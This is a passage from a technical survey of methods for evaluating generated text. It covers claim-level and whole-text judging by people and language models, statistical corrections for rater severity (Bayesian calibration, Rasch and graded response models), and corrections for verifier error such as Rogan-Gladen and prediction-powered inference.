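adjusted score = (units present / all units) × e^min(0, (1 − summary length / reference length) / α)

α was chosen to remove the link between score and length. One system's summaries averaged 78 words, compared with 55 for the references, and the adjustment reduced that system's score from 44.5 to 34.9 percent.

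The table shows agreement between workers, and how the systems' average scores correlated with their adjusted unit scores and average lengths.

| Method | Agreement (alpha) | Correlation with unit score | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, without the article | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Coverage rating, with the article | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.88 |
| Similarity rating, with the reference | 0.27 | 0.76 | −0.55 |
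| Unit check, with the reference | 0.75 | – | −0.30 |

The last two rows keep the evidence the same but change the unit and the scale. Agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.75, while the systems' scores remained fairly similar. The coverage and similarity ratings differ mainly in the evidence, and their correlation was −0.25. The ranking therefore depended more on what the workers compared a summary with than on whether they split it into facts. With only 12 systems, these correlations are imprecise, and a correlation of −0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.5.

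The workers' prior preferences may have influenced their coverage ratings. These ratings correlated at 0.93 with preferences recorded without the article. Among four workers who had each judged about 20 examples, a worker's coverage scores correlated more strongly with their own preferences (0.40) than with other people's coverage scores (0.19). But some of the link may be legitimate, since people may prefer longer summaries for the extra information.

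GPT-3 had the highest average coverage rating, 3.76, while BRIO, a smaller model trained to summarise, averaged 3.49. In the unit check, however, GPT-3's summaries contained only 27 percent of the reference facts, compared with 43 percent for BRIO's. Workers rated the reference summaries lower than both models' summaries for coverage, at 2.94. A low unit score may therefore mean that a summary covers different content from a reference that workers rated poorly.

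The unit check counts how many units a summary matches but doesn't verify its other claims, so a summary could match every unit and still contain invented facts. Only the length adjustment might lower its score.

### Model judges with whole texts and smaller units

When a model is the judge, an evaluator can change only the instructions. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested prompts on responses that people had already labelled as fully supported by a document or not. One prompt had the model judge the whole response, and another had it judge smaller spans. Both ended in a yes-or-no verdict on the whole response.

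| Judge | Unsupported responses accepted, whole | Unsupported responses accepted, spans | Accuracy, whole | Accuracy, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 21% | 83% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 79% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 65% | 85% | 82% |

Judging spans caught more errors but also rejected more good responses, so overall accuracy fell. Accuracy is misleading here because a judge that accepted every response would have been right about 85 percent of the time. The researchers instead chose prompts by a measure that weights good and bad responses equally. The models tested are old, and the best prompt differed between them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a later version with new judges, for which the developers retested the prompts on 320 labelled responses.

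Checking a summary in smaller units doesn't always help a model judge its faithfulness. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with human labels. For faithfulness, the correlation was 0.84 when GPT-4 scored the whole summary and 0.83 when it checked each sentence. For completeness, the correlation was 0.31 when GPT-4 scored the whole summary and 0.69 when it looked for each item on a list of key facts.

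The completeness test gave the list-based method an advantage. The whole-summary prompt asked about coherence, which the researchers used as a substitute for completeness, and the human labels came from the same list of facts that GPT-4 received. When GPT-4 extracted the key facts itself, the correlation was 0.57.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared three sets of instructions for a model judge. The judge labelled each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Under the first set of instructions, the judge split the answer into claims. Under the second, it split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer. Under the third, it judged the answer as a whole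 using a list of criteria. The categories and evidence were the same for all three.

The test used 400 answers from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, QAMPARI has questions whose answers are long lists, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite misconceptions. In each set, half of the answers copied the reference exactly. Each of the others gave only half of the correct answers in ASQA and QAMPARI, and was false in TruthfulQA. The table shows accuracy for three judges, and the average number of tokens (pieces of words) that Opus 4.6 read and wrote per answer.

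| Dataset | Method | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Tokens, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Split the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 570 |
| ASQA | Judge as a whole | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 493 |
| ASQA | Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 631 |
| QAMPARI | Split the answer | 97.5% | 92.8% | 95.3% | 803 |
| QAMPARI | Judge as a whole | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 511 |
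| QAMPARI | Split the reference | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 862 |
| TruthfulQA | Split the answer | 97.5% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 336 |
| TruthfulQA | Judge as a whole | 97.0% | 96.8% | 93.0% | 365 |
| TruthfulQA | Split the reference | 98.5% | 97.3% | 95.5% | 327 |

Splitting the answer did worst on ASQA because a list of an answer's claims doesn't show what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 percent of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the answer, but 87 percent when it split the reference. Splitting the reference used about 28 percent more tokens than judging the answer as a whole. On QAMPARI it used 63 to 69 percent more and brought almost no benefit. Splitting both texts used even more tokens and was less accurate on ASQA than splitting the reference alone.

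The gap doesn't seem to arise because the whole-answer instructions mentioned completeness and the main instructions for splitting the answer did not. On 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 was right about 78 percent of the time when it split the answer, whether or not the instructions mentioned completeness. It was right 88 to 94 percent of the time with three versions of the whole-answer instructions.

For misconceptions, splitting the answer into claims was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than judging it as a whole, perhaps because checking each claim makes a contradiction easier to notice. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and for a fourth judge, Sonnet 4.6, but not for the other two. Splitting was also slightly cheaper.

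The ASQA labels suited the method that split the reference, because that method looks for missing content and the incomplete answers lacked half of the reference's content. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and disagreed with nine of the original labels. All nine were for incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered correct enough to count as supported. One answer gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but not the date Congress passed it.

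These nine labels reversed the ranking for every judge. With the original labels, GPT-4.1 was correct on 49 answers when it split the answer, 50 when it judged the answer whole, and 56 when it split the reference. With Zhang's labels, the figures were 54, 53 and 51, in the same order. Some of these differences amount to a single answer, and one person supplied all the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. The reversal is still informative because it came entirely from a different view of whether a correct but incomplete answer counts as supported.

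### Results by property

The table collects the main comparisons. The faithfulness figures come from Krishna and colleagues, the medical answer figures from Bologna and colleagues, the coverage figures from Liu and colleagues, and the completeness figures from Zhang's tests on ASQA. The studies measured reliability in different ways, so figures can be compared only within the same property. None of these studies compared the methods on readability, which claim checks can't measure.

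| Property | Method | Reliability | Cost per text | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of long summaries | Whole-text rating | Spread of 14.0 points | One judgement | Which statements are wrong |
| Faithfulness of long summaries | Yes or no for each clause | Spread of 7.8 points | About 20 judgements | Omissions, and errors that all checkers overlook |
| Correctness of medical answers | Whole-answer rating | Kappa of 0.74 | 239 seconds for all properties | Which sentences are wrong |
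| Correctness of medical answers | Sentence ratings | Kappa of 0.90 | 460 seconds for all properties | Omissions, and contradictions between sentences |
| Relevance of medical answers | Whole-answer rating | Kappa of 0.71 | As above | Which sentences are irrelevant |
| Relevance of medical answers | Sentence ratings | Kappa of 0.32 | As above | What a sentence adds to the whole answer |
| Coverage of a reference summary | Rating from 1 to 5 | Alpha of 0.27 | One judgement | Which facts are absent |
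| Coverage of a reference summary | Yes or no for each content unit | Alpha of 0.75 | About 11 judgements, after someone writes the units | Invented facts, and good content that the reference lacks |
| Completeness, with a model as judge | Whole-answer verdict | Not measured; accuracy of 70 to 85% | 410 to 493 tokens | Many omissions |
| Completeness, with a model as judge | Splitting the reference | Not measured; accuracy of 87 to 98% | 526 to 631 tokens | False claims about things the reference doesn't mention |

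## How to correct ratings for differences between raters

Suppose one rater gives the bridge answer a 3 for readability and another gives it a 4. The first rater may be severe and score everything low. The lower score may also be random noise, because the same rater might have chosen 4 on another day. Or the rater may have hesitated between 3 and 4 and would have reported this if the form had allowed it.

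Averaging more ratings reduces noise but does not remove a stable bias, such as severity or centrality. A statistical model can estimate and remove this bias if the raters' work overlaps. Neither method accounts for a rater's own doubt unless the evaluator records it.

### Bayesian calibration

*Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov and Miller, 2018) compared three search methods for choosing a chatbot's words, using the same trained model for all three. Greedy search takes the likeliest next word each time. Beam search keeps several candidate replies open, and iterative beam search repeats the process while avoiding candidates it has already explored. In about 200 conversations, 41 crowd workers talked to one of the three versions or to another person, then scored the conversation from 1 to 4. Some workers gave the same version much higher scores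 than others did.

Kulikov and Miller treated each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the system + bias of the annotator + noise

Only the score is visible, so the model starts with assumptions about quality, bias and noise. It assumes that a system's average quality could lie anywhere from 1 to 4, that annotators' biases average zero, and that both the biases and the noise have a standard deviation of one point. Bayesian inference then finds the quality and bias values that best fit the scores and these assumptions.

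The assumptions make the correction cautious. Suppose the quality of each system were already known, and an annotator's scores were on average one point too low. After n conversations, the model would estimate the annotator's bias as n/(n + 1) of a point and treat the rest as noise. The estimated bias would be half a point after one conversation and 0.83 points after five, about the number each worker completed.

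| Partner in the conversation | Average score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 ± 0.24 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 ± 0.27 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 ± 0.23 |
| Person | 3.62 | 3.37 ± 0.22 |

Iterative beam search scored higher than beam search before calibration and lower afterwards, but the calibrated gap of 0.03 points is far smaller than the uncertainty (the ± figures are standard deviations). Calibration removed an apparent difference without showing that either method is better. Greedy search fell further behind, with the gap growing from 0.11 to 0.40 points. Even that gap is only about 1.1 times its own standard deviation if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

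This model treats scores as points on a continuous line, so it can predict a 4.6 on a scale that ends at 4. It also assumes that an annotator's bias shifts every score equally, but a generous annotator can't give more than a 4 to a conversation that already deserves one.

### Unequal steps between scores

A related problem is that averaging treats the steps between ratings as equal. Suppose model A's two answers get 4 and 4, and model B's get 3 and 5. Both models average 4, but if the step from 4 to 5 is larger than the step from 3 to 4, model B is better.

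Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that nobody can verify that an annotator perceives the steps on a Likert scale as equal. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one gave a reason. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites evidence that treating them as equal makes real differences harder to detect.

Other researchers consider the worry exaggerated. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) notes that the argument has lasted more than 50 years, and cites several defences of averages before using them. Averages are probably safe when two systems are far apart and raters use the whole scale. They are riskier when most scores are at the top, because the comparison depends heavily on the size of one or two steps. An ordinal model avoids assuming that the steps are equal by using only the order of the scores and estimating the steps from the data.

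### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model is an ordinal model that separates the quality of a text from the severity of its raters and the difficulty of the criteria. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that test designers use to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to ratings of AI output. For each pair of neighbouring scores, the model predicts how likely a rater is to choose the higher one, k, over the lower one, k − 1:

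log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. It is zero when the two scores are equally likely and positive when the higher one is more likely. The four terms on the right are in the same unit, the logit:

- θ is the quality of the text.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. If raters give high scores for accuracy less readily than for grammar, accuracy has a higher δ.
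- ρ is the severity of the rater.
- τ is the threshold between the two scores. Each step on the scale has its own threshold, and the distances between them need not be equal.

Suppose a text has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right side is 1.0 − 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. To turn this into a probability:

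P(4 rather than 3) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.0) = 0.73

For a severe rater with a severity of 0.8, the right side is −0.3 and the probability is 0.43. The lenient rater is therefore more likely to give the text a 4 than a 3, while the severe rater is more likely to give the same text a 3.

Repeating this for every step gives the probability of each score. The table uses thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

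| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (−0.5) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 41% | 41% | 4.2 |
| Severe (0.8) | 4% | 20% | 40% | 29% | 8% | 3.2 |

The raters differ by about one point on this text. On an excellent text with a quality of 4.0, both would usually give a 5, and their average ratings would differ by only about 0.1. Unlike Kulikov and Miller's sum, the Rasch model therefore accounts for the ends of the scale.

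Fitting the model means finding the values of θ, δ, ρ and τ that make the observed scores most likely. The model needs no separate noise term because it predicts probabilities rather than exact scores.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also give each rater their own thresholds, so centrality can be detected as a wide spacing between them. A rater whose thresholds are far apart gives a 5 only to very good texts and a 1 only to very bad ones. For example, a rater of average severity with the thresholds in the table would give a 5 to a text with a quality of 2.0 about 57 percent of the time. If the thresholds were three times as far apart, the figure would be 5 percent.

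### Why raters must overlap

Adding 1 to the quality of every text and to the severity of every rater leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies, so the analyst has to choose it, for example by setting the average severity to zero. When all the ratings are connected, this choice doesn't change the differences between texts.

If two groups of raters rate none of the same texts, their ratings have no common zero point, and no statistical correction can separate worse texts from harsher raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per text, but they stress that repeated ratings are not enough unless the groups also share texts.

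### Corrected ratings of OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the correction on ratings that OpenAI had collected for a study of training with human feedback. The ratings were of news article summaries from nineteen sources. Most of the sources were language models, but people wrote one set of summaries, and another set consisted of each article's first three sentences. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, which produced 6,312 ratings.

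Raters agreed moderately on factual accuracy and less on coherence, which meant how easy the summary was to read. For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence. Raters had the article to check accuracy against, and their instructions set a maximum accuracy rating of 5 for a summary with even one unsupported detail, but included no such rule for coherence.

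The raters gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5 percent of the time. Kappa was much lower, partly because most raters repeatedly gave 7s for accuracy and coherence. By the model's estimates, three raters were consistently lenient and three were relatively severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

Correcting for these differences changed the ranking of the models. T5, which was trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average. A model trained on summaries from the same news collection came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to severe raters, including Rater 10, who had scored the model that moved up to first.

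Some of the change came from using an ordinal model rather than from correcting for raters. An ordinal model with no terms for raters was enough to move the language model trained with human feedback from third place to second.

### Whether the corrected scores share a scale

The corrected scores are probably not comparable between sources of summaries, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each source. Suppose the raters of system A have severities of 0.8 and 1.2, and those of system B have severities of −0.5 and −0.1. If each analysis sets its own average severity to zero, both pairs become −0.2 and 0.2. If both systems have a true quality of 1.0, A would then get an estimate of 0.0 and B an estimate of 1.3. The correction would remove differences between raters within each system but keep the difference between the two groups of raters, which distorts the comparison.

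The study's design adds to the doubt. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they worked on, so a severe rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, and correcting for severity should have had little effect on the ranking. The large change in the ranking could come from gaps in that design or from 19 scales with different zeros.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with an extra term for each system, but it had no unique solution. This may be because each summary belongs to only one system, so adding a constant to a system's term and subtracting it from the quality of each of its summaries gives the same predictions. A simpler approach would be to fit all the summaries together with one severity value per rater, then average the quality estimates for each system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept,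 and the new ranking needs to be checked with a joint fit like this before anyone relies on it.

Another problem is that the model gives each summary a single quality for all four properties. The four scores rose and fell together (their internal consistency averaged 0.85), but a halo effect would produce the same pattern. A fluent summary with a serious error would get an intermediate quality, which describes neither its readability nor its accuracy. To measure these separately, an evaluator should fit a separate model for each property.

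### Language models as severe and lenient raters

Language models that act as judges also differ in severity, often by more than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Yet the judges looked almost equally good by the usual test, correlation with the human scores, which ignores severity. Their correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

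On a set of English essays, the most and least severe of 11 judges differed by 15 to 33 percent of the scale, depending on the task, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent. Even after allowing for the wider range expected from 11 judges than from two people, the judges' severities were 8 to 15 times as spread out as the human raters'.

A new version of a judge can be more or less severe than the old one. Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and all five version changes that Sunkavalli tested produced a shift too large to attribute to chance. A developer who replaced the judge halfway through a project could mistake such a shift for a decline in the quality of the texts. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five shifts.

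Averaging repeated scores from one judge made them more stable, but the judge's bias remained. Subtracting each judge's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points. Most of the error therefore came from disagreement about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges, wrongly failed 56 percent of all the essays, going by the human scores. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent.

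A single severity value can also be too simple to describe a rater. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fitted Rasch models to ratings of hateful comments on social media. The survey asked ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. All nine language models in the main test were more inclined than the median person to rate comments as hateful. But when severity was allowed to vary by question, the language models were stricter than people about calling a comment dehumanising or violent, and more willing to use the general label "hate speech". Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the language models noticeably more reluctant to give high ratings.

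Thresholds should rise with the score, but in the models' ratings they were out of order for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. At least one middle score was therefore never the most likely choice for any comment, so the five-point scale had fewer than five useful points. The models still agreed well on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.76, so agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. An evaluator who finds disordered thresholds can merge neighbouring scores and refit the statistical model.

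### Stable judges that disagree with people

The Rasch model assumes that all raters respond equally strongly to differences in quality. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use the graded response model, which drops this assumption:

P(score of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here β is the threshold for reaching score k, and α measures how sharply the scores respond to quality. When α is low, a good text and a bad one have similar chances of a high score. Choi and colleagues gave each judge four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with some words replaced by synonyms. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but a text's quality is the same across versions.

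Choi and colleagues required a judge to use the scale consistently across the four versions of its instructions and to have a reliability of at least 0.7. They report that only two of seven judges, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, met both conditions when rating whether summaries were consistent with their source. GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of 0.88, but small changes to its instructions greatly altered how it used the scale. Reliability in this test measures only how consistently one judge's ratings reflect the same differences between texts.

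Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, show that two panels of raters can each be reliable and still disagree widely about quality. They fitted one Rasch model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and another to ratings of the same summaries by 17 small open models. The reliability of the quality estimates was 0.86 for the people and 0.95 for the models, but the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37. Under the ceiling that Xiao and colleagues describe, these reliabilities would have allowed a correlation of up to 0.90, so the panels were consistently measuring partly different things. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert raters and the seven largest models.

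They also measured how far each rating was from the statistical model's prediction, as a sign of how difficult the judgement was. After the correction for severity and quality, people and language models still had trouble with different cases. Language models found it especially hard to judge consistency with the source, while people had more trouble judging coherence. An evaluator could use this to divide the work between them, but the result comes from one collection of summaries and from language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

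### Small samples and unusual populations

Item response theory developed around exams, in which thousands of students answer perhaps 50 questions. In AI evaluation, a few dozen models often answer thousands of questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 such situations using data from six benchmarks. They found that the classical methods of fitting item response models could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve, for example because they fell into clusters.

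These simulations concern models that answer questions, so they do not directly show how well a Rasch model corrects ratings. But rating studies face a similar shortage of data, because they often have only a handful of raters, some of whom score few texts. In Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's study, many centrality estimates came from small samples and may be mostly noise. Fitting separate thresholds for 15 raters on a seven-point scale requires estimating 90 numbers, in addition to severity and quality.

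An evaluator can test a correction by simulating ratings with known rater severities, using the same number of raters and texts as the real study, and checking whether the statistical model recovers those severities. With only a few raters, it may be safer to have every rater score every text and compare the simple averages, because this depends less on the model's assumptions.

### What raters say about their own doubt

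A severity estimate describes a rater's habits, so an evaluator who wants to know how sure the rater was about a particular text has to ask. *Decomposing Generalization* (Govindarajan, Van Durme and White, 2019), a study of language, asked crowd workers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a word referred to a particular thing, and then had them rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

Raters use confidence scales differently too, and some of the workers always chose 5. Govindarajan and colleagues therefore converted each rating to its position among that person's own ratings:

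adjusted confidence = share of ratings below this one + half the share equal to it

If a worker always chooses 5, each rating becomes 0.5 because it carries no information. If another worker chooses 5 for only a tenth of the answers, each of those 5s becomes 0.95.

The adjusted confidence then enters a model that estimates a value for each word. A yes pulls the value above zero, a no pulls it below, and the confidence determines how far. If a worker says yes with an adjusted confidence of 0.95, there is a penalty unless the word's value plus the worker's own bias towards yes reaches 0.95. For a hesitant yes at 0.10, the sum only has to reach 0.10. Fitting the model means finding values and biases that keep the total penalty small, so confident answers have more influence and a worker who says yes to everything has less.

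Workers in this study agreed more when they were confident. For the question about particular things, kappa was an estimated 0.77 when both workers were fully confident and 0.21 when at least one had the lowest confidence. But confident people can still be wrong, as many were in Si and colleagues' study, and giving extra weight to confident ratings would make such mistakes count for more.

An evaluator could ask raters for a probability, such as an 80 percent chance that a claim is true, instead of a separate confidence rating. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) presents an item response model that accepts probabilities alongside yes-or-no answers. It was designed for language models taking a test, so it would need to be tested separately with raters. Whether raters give confidence ratings or probabilities, the evaluator should first compare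 their confidence with their accuracy on texts whose faults are known.

### Errors that all raters share

All these models learn about bias from disagreement. If every rater makes the same mistake about a text, there is no disagreement to learn from. In Kulikov and Miller's terms:

score = (quality + shared error) + bias of the annotator + noise

We can estimate only the sum in the brackets from the scores, so the estimated quality includes the shared error. This error shifts all the scores equally if it is the same for every text, but it distorts comparisons if it affects some texts more than others, as happened with assertive wording in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

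The three raters discussed earlier each gave the bridge answer 5 for accuracy and the clumsy but correct answer 2. A Rasch model would fit their scores very well, with equal severity estimates for all three raters and a higher accuracy estimate for the bridge answer.

Language models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a verifier does with a claim and a passage. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the one most often chosen by 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is:

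effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a φ of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, but if their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. Methods that weight judges by their accuracy or estimate their error rates closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

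A statistical model can correct for an error that raters share if the evaluator suspects its cause and can measure that cause. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, added terms for an answer's length, its position in a pair and whether it came from the judge's own family of models. In a set of comparisons judged by GPT-4, longer answers and answers from GPT-4's own family had an advantage. Katoch and colleagues warn that collecting more comparisons without such terms only narrows the margin of error around a biased estimate.

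But these terms can remove real quality along with bias. A longer answer may be better because it contains more information, and scores from GPT-4 alone can't show whether it favours models from its own family or whether those models write better answers. Oddly, models from the judge's family received the largest score increases, although removing favouritism should lower their scores.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from errors that judges share, without specifying those errors in advance. Their method looks for several hidden influences on the judges' scores. One might affect every judge, while another, such as a bias toward long answers, might affect only some. The method treats the influence with the strongest effect across the panel as quality and the others as bias. On 12 public datasets, it reduced errors by up to 26.8 percent compared with other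 ways of combining judges' scores.

But if confident prose sways all the judges more than accuracy does, this rule will treat confidence as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of texts with human ratings when the rule may fail. For accuracy, the raters of those texts have to check the facts, or their ratings may contain the same error and the correction will preserve it. Evaluators can also use checked labels to estimate how often a judge is wrong and adjust the scores.

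## How to correct claim scores for checking errors

A verifier can reject a supported claim or accept an unsupported one. These mistakes rarely cancel out, so the share of claims that a verifier accepts is usually a biased estimate of factual precision. If people check a sample of the claims, an evaluator can estimate the bias and correct for it.

### How a verifier's errors distort scores

Suppose a verifier correctly labels 90 percent of supported claims (its sensitivity) and 70 percent of unsupported ones (its specificity). Two systems, A and B, each write texts containing 600 claims.

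| System | Supported claims | True precision | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Observed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.83 | 450 | 30 | 0.80 |
| B | 440 | 0.73 | 396 | 48 | 0.74 |

The verifier underrates A, slightly overrates B, and shrinks the gap between them from ten points to six. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) uses the same error rates as an example and shows that the bias changes direction at a precision of 0.75. Below 0.75, the verifier wrongly accepts more claims than it wrongly rejects, and above it the reverse is true.

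If the verifier's error rates are the same for both systems, it shrinks the gap between their scores but keeps their order, given enough claims; if the rates differ, the order can change. Automatic measures have often misordered systems in practice. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, compared several older measures with human preferences between chatbots, summarisers and translation systems. The measures agreed with people on only about half of the pairs of systems, and scored the wrong system significantly higher in 10 to 20 percent.

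### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works for claims too. Let θ be the true precision, p the share of claims the verifier accepts, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The accepted claims are the supported ones it got right plus the unsupported ones it got wrong:

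p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The corrected score for system A is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.83. For system B it is 0.44 / 0.60, or 0.73.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the verifier separates supported claims from unsupported ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often. A verifier that accepts everything can have high accuracy if most claims are supported, but its J is 0.

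In practice people have to estimate q₁ and q₀ by checking a sample of claims. If they check m₁ claims that turn out to be supported and m₀ that turn out not to be, and the verifier labels n others, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / J²

Running the verifier on more claims reduces only the first term. With 100 checked claims of each kind, system A's corrected score would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.92 even if the verifier labelled an unlimited number of claims. A low J increases all three terms. The formula can give impossible values. With these error rates, for example, it would correct an observed precision of 0.25 to −0.08. Lee and colleagues cut such values off at 0 or 1.

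Sensitivity and specificity are easy to confuse with another pair of figures. Amatya and colleagues reported that VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted and 65 percent of those it rejected. These are shares of its verdicts, whereas the correction needs shares of the supported and unsupported claims, so an evaluator can't use them as q₁ and q₀. But they allow a simpler correction:

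θ = p × (share of accepted claims that are supported) + (1 − p) × (share of rejected claims that are supported)

VeriScore accepted about 43 percent of the claims in the original model's biographies. If the audit's rates applied to those claims, the true share would be 0.43 × 0.97 + 0.57 × 0.35, or about 62 percent. This estimate is rough because the audit's rates leave out claims the annotators disagreed on.

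### When error rates differ between systems

One system's claims may be harder to verify than another's. If B writes about obscure subjects, a search may miss the evidence for many of its supported claims. The verifier may also accept more of B's mistakes if B words them more plausibly. The table shows B's true precision under different error rates, with its observed precision still at 0.74 and A's true precision at 0.83.

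| B's supported claims labelled correctly | B's unsupported claims labelled correctly | B's true precision | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.73 | A, by 0.10 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.88 | B, by 0.05 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.60 | A, by 0.23 |

An evaluator who applied A's error rates to B would report 0.73 in every case.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an example in which using one set of error rates for both models made a comparison much worse. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with the shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49 points.

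The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the same error rates could not be used to correct both models' scores. Estimating the rates separately removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference between the models then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Sharing a correction isn't safe even when the values of J are similar. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, along with a confidence interval for the difference in J. That requires human labels for every system, so much of the labeling that sharing would avoid has to be done anyway.

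### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. An evaluator draws a random sample of the claims, has people check them, and calculates how far the human average differs from the verifier's average on that sample. Adding this difference to the verifier's score for all the claims gives the estimate:

estimate = verifier's score on all claims + (human score on the sample − verifier's score on the sample)

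Suppose the verifier accepts 80 percent of all claims and 79 percent of those in the sample, while people judge 83 percent of the sample to be supported. The corrected estimate is 0.80 + (0.83 − 0.79), or 0.84.

A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the verifier gets:

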